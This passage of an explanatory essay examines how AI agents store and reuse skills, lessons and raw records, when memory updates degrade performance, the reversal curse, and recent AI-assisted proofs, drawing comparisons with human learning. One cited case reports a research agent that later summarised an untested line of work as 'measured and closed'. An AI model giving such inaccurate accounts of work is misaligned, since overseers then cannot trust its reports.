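### How much of the store gets used

*SpatialCraft* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse directly. Its agent answers questions about distances and positions in pictures, using tools that measure depth or outline objects. The agent stores skills, which are procedures with conditions for starting and stopping, and "experiences", which are tactics for single steps. Most experiences belong to a skill and appear only while the agent is using it. Skills and experiences are both much like the IF–THEN rules of expert physicists.

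With GPT-5.4-mini and its stored skills and experiences, the agent answered 70.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 55.2% with the tools but no memory and 61.5% when it retrieved raw records of earlier attempts. It used 94% of its skills and 85% of its experiences at least once, but only 39% of the raw records. A high percentage is easier to reach with a small store, since 94% of 12 skills is about 11, while 39% of 175 records is 68. SpatialCraft also started with six general skills written in advance, which the systems it was compared with did not have. Still, its store was much smaller, at about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 159,600 for the raw records.

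Timing mattered too. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 65.7% when the agent received all its tactics without links to particular skills. Liu and colleagues think a tactic shown at the start of a task is often missing from the step where it would help.

The researchers also measured how much each tactic helped, which is nearly impossible to do with a person. The agent tried each question four times, and each tactic was available in two attempts chosen at random. If the agent succeeded in both attempts with the tactic and in one of the two without it, the tactic scored 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for that question. Tactics with an average score of zero or below were deleted. When a language model instead judged which tactics to keep, accuracy dropped to 63.4%, so a lesson that sounds useful may not help.

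Counting how often an agent reuses its tools can miss other kinds of reuse. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models control a two-armed robot in 18 tasks and revise their code, tools and notes between attempts. Counting modified versions, Claude Opus 5.5 reused 35% of its tools in later rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reused 17% and GPT-6 Sol reused 9%. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 15 of the 18 tasks and hardly used tools, but it kept rereading its notes. In a separate test on six tasks, its success rate in later rounds fell from 41.7% with its full history to 8.3% without it. Much of the benefit came from knowing how earlier attempts had scored and why they had failed, since withholding only that information cut success to 13.9%.

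### Raw records or distilled lessons?

Azam and colleagues found that raw records raised success on similar web tasks by 6 points, while reflections raised it by 11. Kim and colleagues also found that more abstract memories helped more, in their case across different kinds of programming. Success was 52.3% with no memory, 53.4% with raw records and 56.0% with insights. The memories mostly carried over ways of working, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing each change. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from strategies for particular algorithms. Kim's results give some support to the general-method reading, though every task in that study involved programming.

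*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a stream of grid puzzles and varied what the model did with each puzzle.

| What the model kept | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Lessons that it kept rewriting | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it only added to, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
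| Lessons that it only added to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records | 76.6% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differed in two ways. Azam and Kim's agents wrote each lesson once, whereas Zhang's model had to revise its lessons after every puzzle, and the table shows that rewriting did the most damage. Zhang's test puzzles also came from the same families as the stored ones, so a raw example was often close to what the model needed, but raw examples are less useful when the new problem is of a different kind.

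Rewriting stored lessons could even make a model fail at tasks it could already do. GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles ten times with the correct solutions available, updating its lessons after each one, and ended up solving only about half. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle. More capable agents that managed their own memories also improved for a while and then declined.

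Zhang and colleagues say one cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, which are the IF half of an IF–THEN rule. A rule for picking up an object and putting it somewhere then interferes with a task in which the agent must clean the object first. *From Experiments to Decisions* (Cheng, 2026) describes the same loss in a research project run by agents. One agent correctly noted that a line of work had stopped before anyone tested it, because the idea was not new. About 51 minutes later, the same agent summarised every line of work, including that one, as "measured and closed".

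One remedy is to keep the original records alongside the lessons drawn from them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that an agent can then check a lesson's assumptions when a new task differs from the old one.

### When memory makes an agent worse

A stored procedure can badly hurt an agent's performance when a new task resembles an old one but has the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) reports such a case in a text-based science game. An agent with no memory succeeded, but one with a memory retrieved the wrong procedure, followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. When researchers linked each procedure to a warning about its opposite, the success rate across the game rose from 78.7% to between 89.8% and 96.7%. The agent made a mistake like that of Luchins's students with the water jars, except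 that the agent never checked whether the procedure worked.

Kim and colleagues describe an agent that tried to use a file-writing routine from the language R in a C++ program. Clutter is another danger, as it was for programs with the utility problem. *LifeMem* (2026) found that agents with unstructured memories retrieved more irrelevant past attempts as they learned more tasks.

Azam and colleagues also found that memory could make an agent fail at tasks it had already solved. When their agent repeated these tasks, it succeeded at no more than 84% of them, even with the best kinds of reflection. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since an agent without memory will not always solve the same task twice either.

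### Facts a model has but cannot produce

A model also stores knowledge in its weights, and it can fail to retrieve that knowledge when it is needed. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Over many such pairs, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child 33%.

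This happens because most training sentences about the pair start with the famous son, so the model gets practice at producing the mother's name after his and little practice at the reverse. The French pupil who knows a word only as the answer to a translation question has similar trouble. If the prompt includes the sentence about Cruise's mother, a model can easily answer in both directions. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they can sometimes get round the problem by thinking of possible sons and recalling each one's mother, which is the direction they have practised.

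### Did all that memorising lead to discoveries?

In an August 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models had memorised much of what people have written but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure. Don Swanson had made almost exactly this kind of connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

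It was a good challenge in 2023, but models have since made discoveries, including some that mathematicians had sought for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discussed both on his blog, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*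 (November 2026).

Patel's premise is therefore now false. But the proofs do not show that memorising was enough, because the models of 2026 differ from those of 2023 in many ways besides how much they have stored, including long training in reasoning. If that training gave the models a better way to reuse what they had stored, the conditional reading would predict the proofs. However, nobody has separated the effect of the training from the effect of a larger store.

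Patel's example was also about noticing something without being asked. People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is no less a discovery for that, but it doesn't show how often a model working on something else would notice that two things it knows fit together.

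Research without a proof checker has gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so knowing of the idea was not enough.

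In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is almost the reverse of inert knowledge, because the models used what they knew but seem to have stopped looking too soon, like the chess players who saw the smothered mate.

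### What machines can tell us about people

The experiments with agents show that storing knowledge and finding it can be separated, because researchers changed one without changing the other. But the knowledge was stored as text outside the model, which is more like a person's notebook than a person's memory, and a better index makes a notebook more useful to anyone. A model's weights are closer to human memory, and in weights, storing knowledge and finding it are hard to separate. The training that taught GPT-4 the name of Tom Cruise's mother also determined which questions would bring it out, much as people who equate organisation with reuse would expect.

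We can infer little about people from the sizes of these effects. Raw records are practical for an agent because it can reread a long record word for word before every task. A student cannot, so Zhang and colleagues' results do not show that students should stop summarising. An agent with a dozen stored skills also draws on what it learned from a vast amount of text, and nobody knows how useful the skills would be without that knowledge.

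AI systems are more useful as a source of ideas to test on people. To test whether lessons do harm when they are separated from the conditions under which they apply, a teacher could give two classes the same rule, tell only one class when it fails, and compare how often each class misapplies it a month later.
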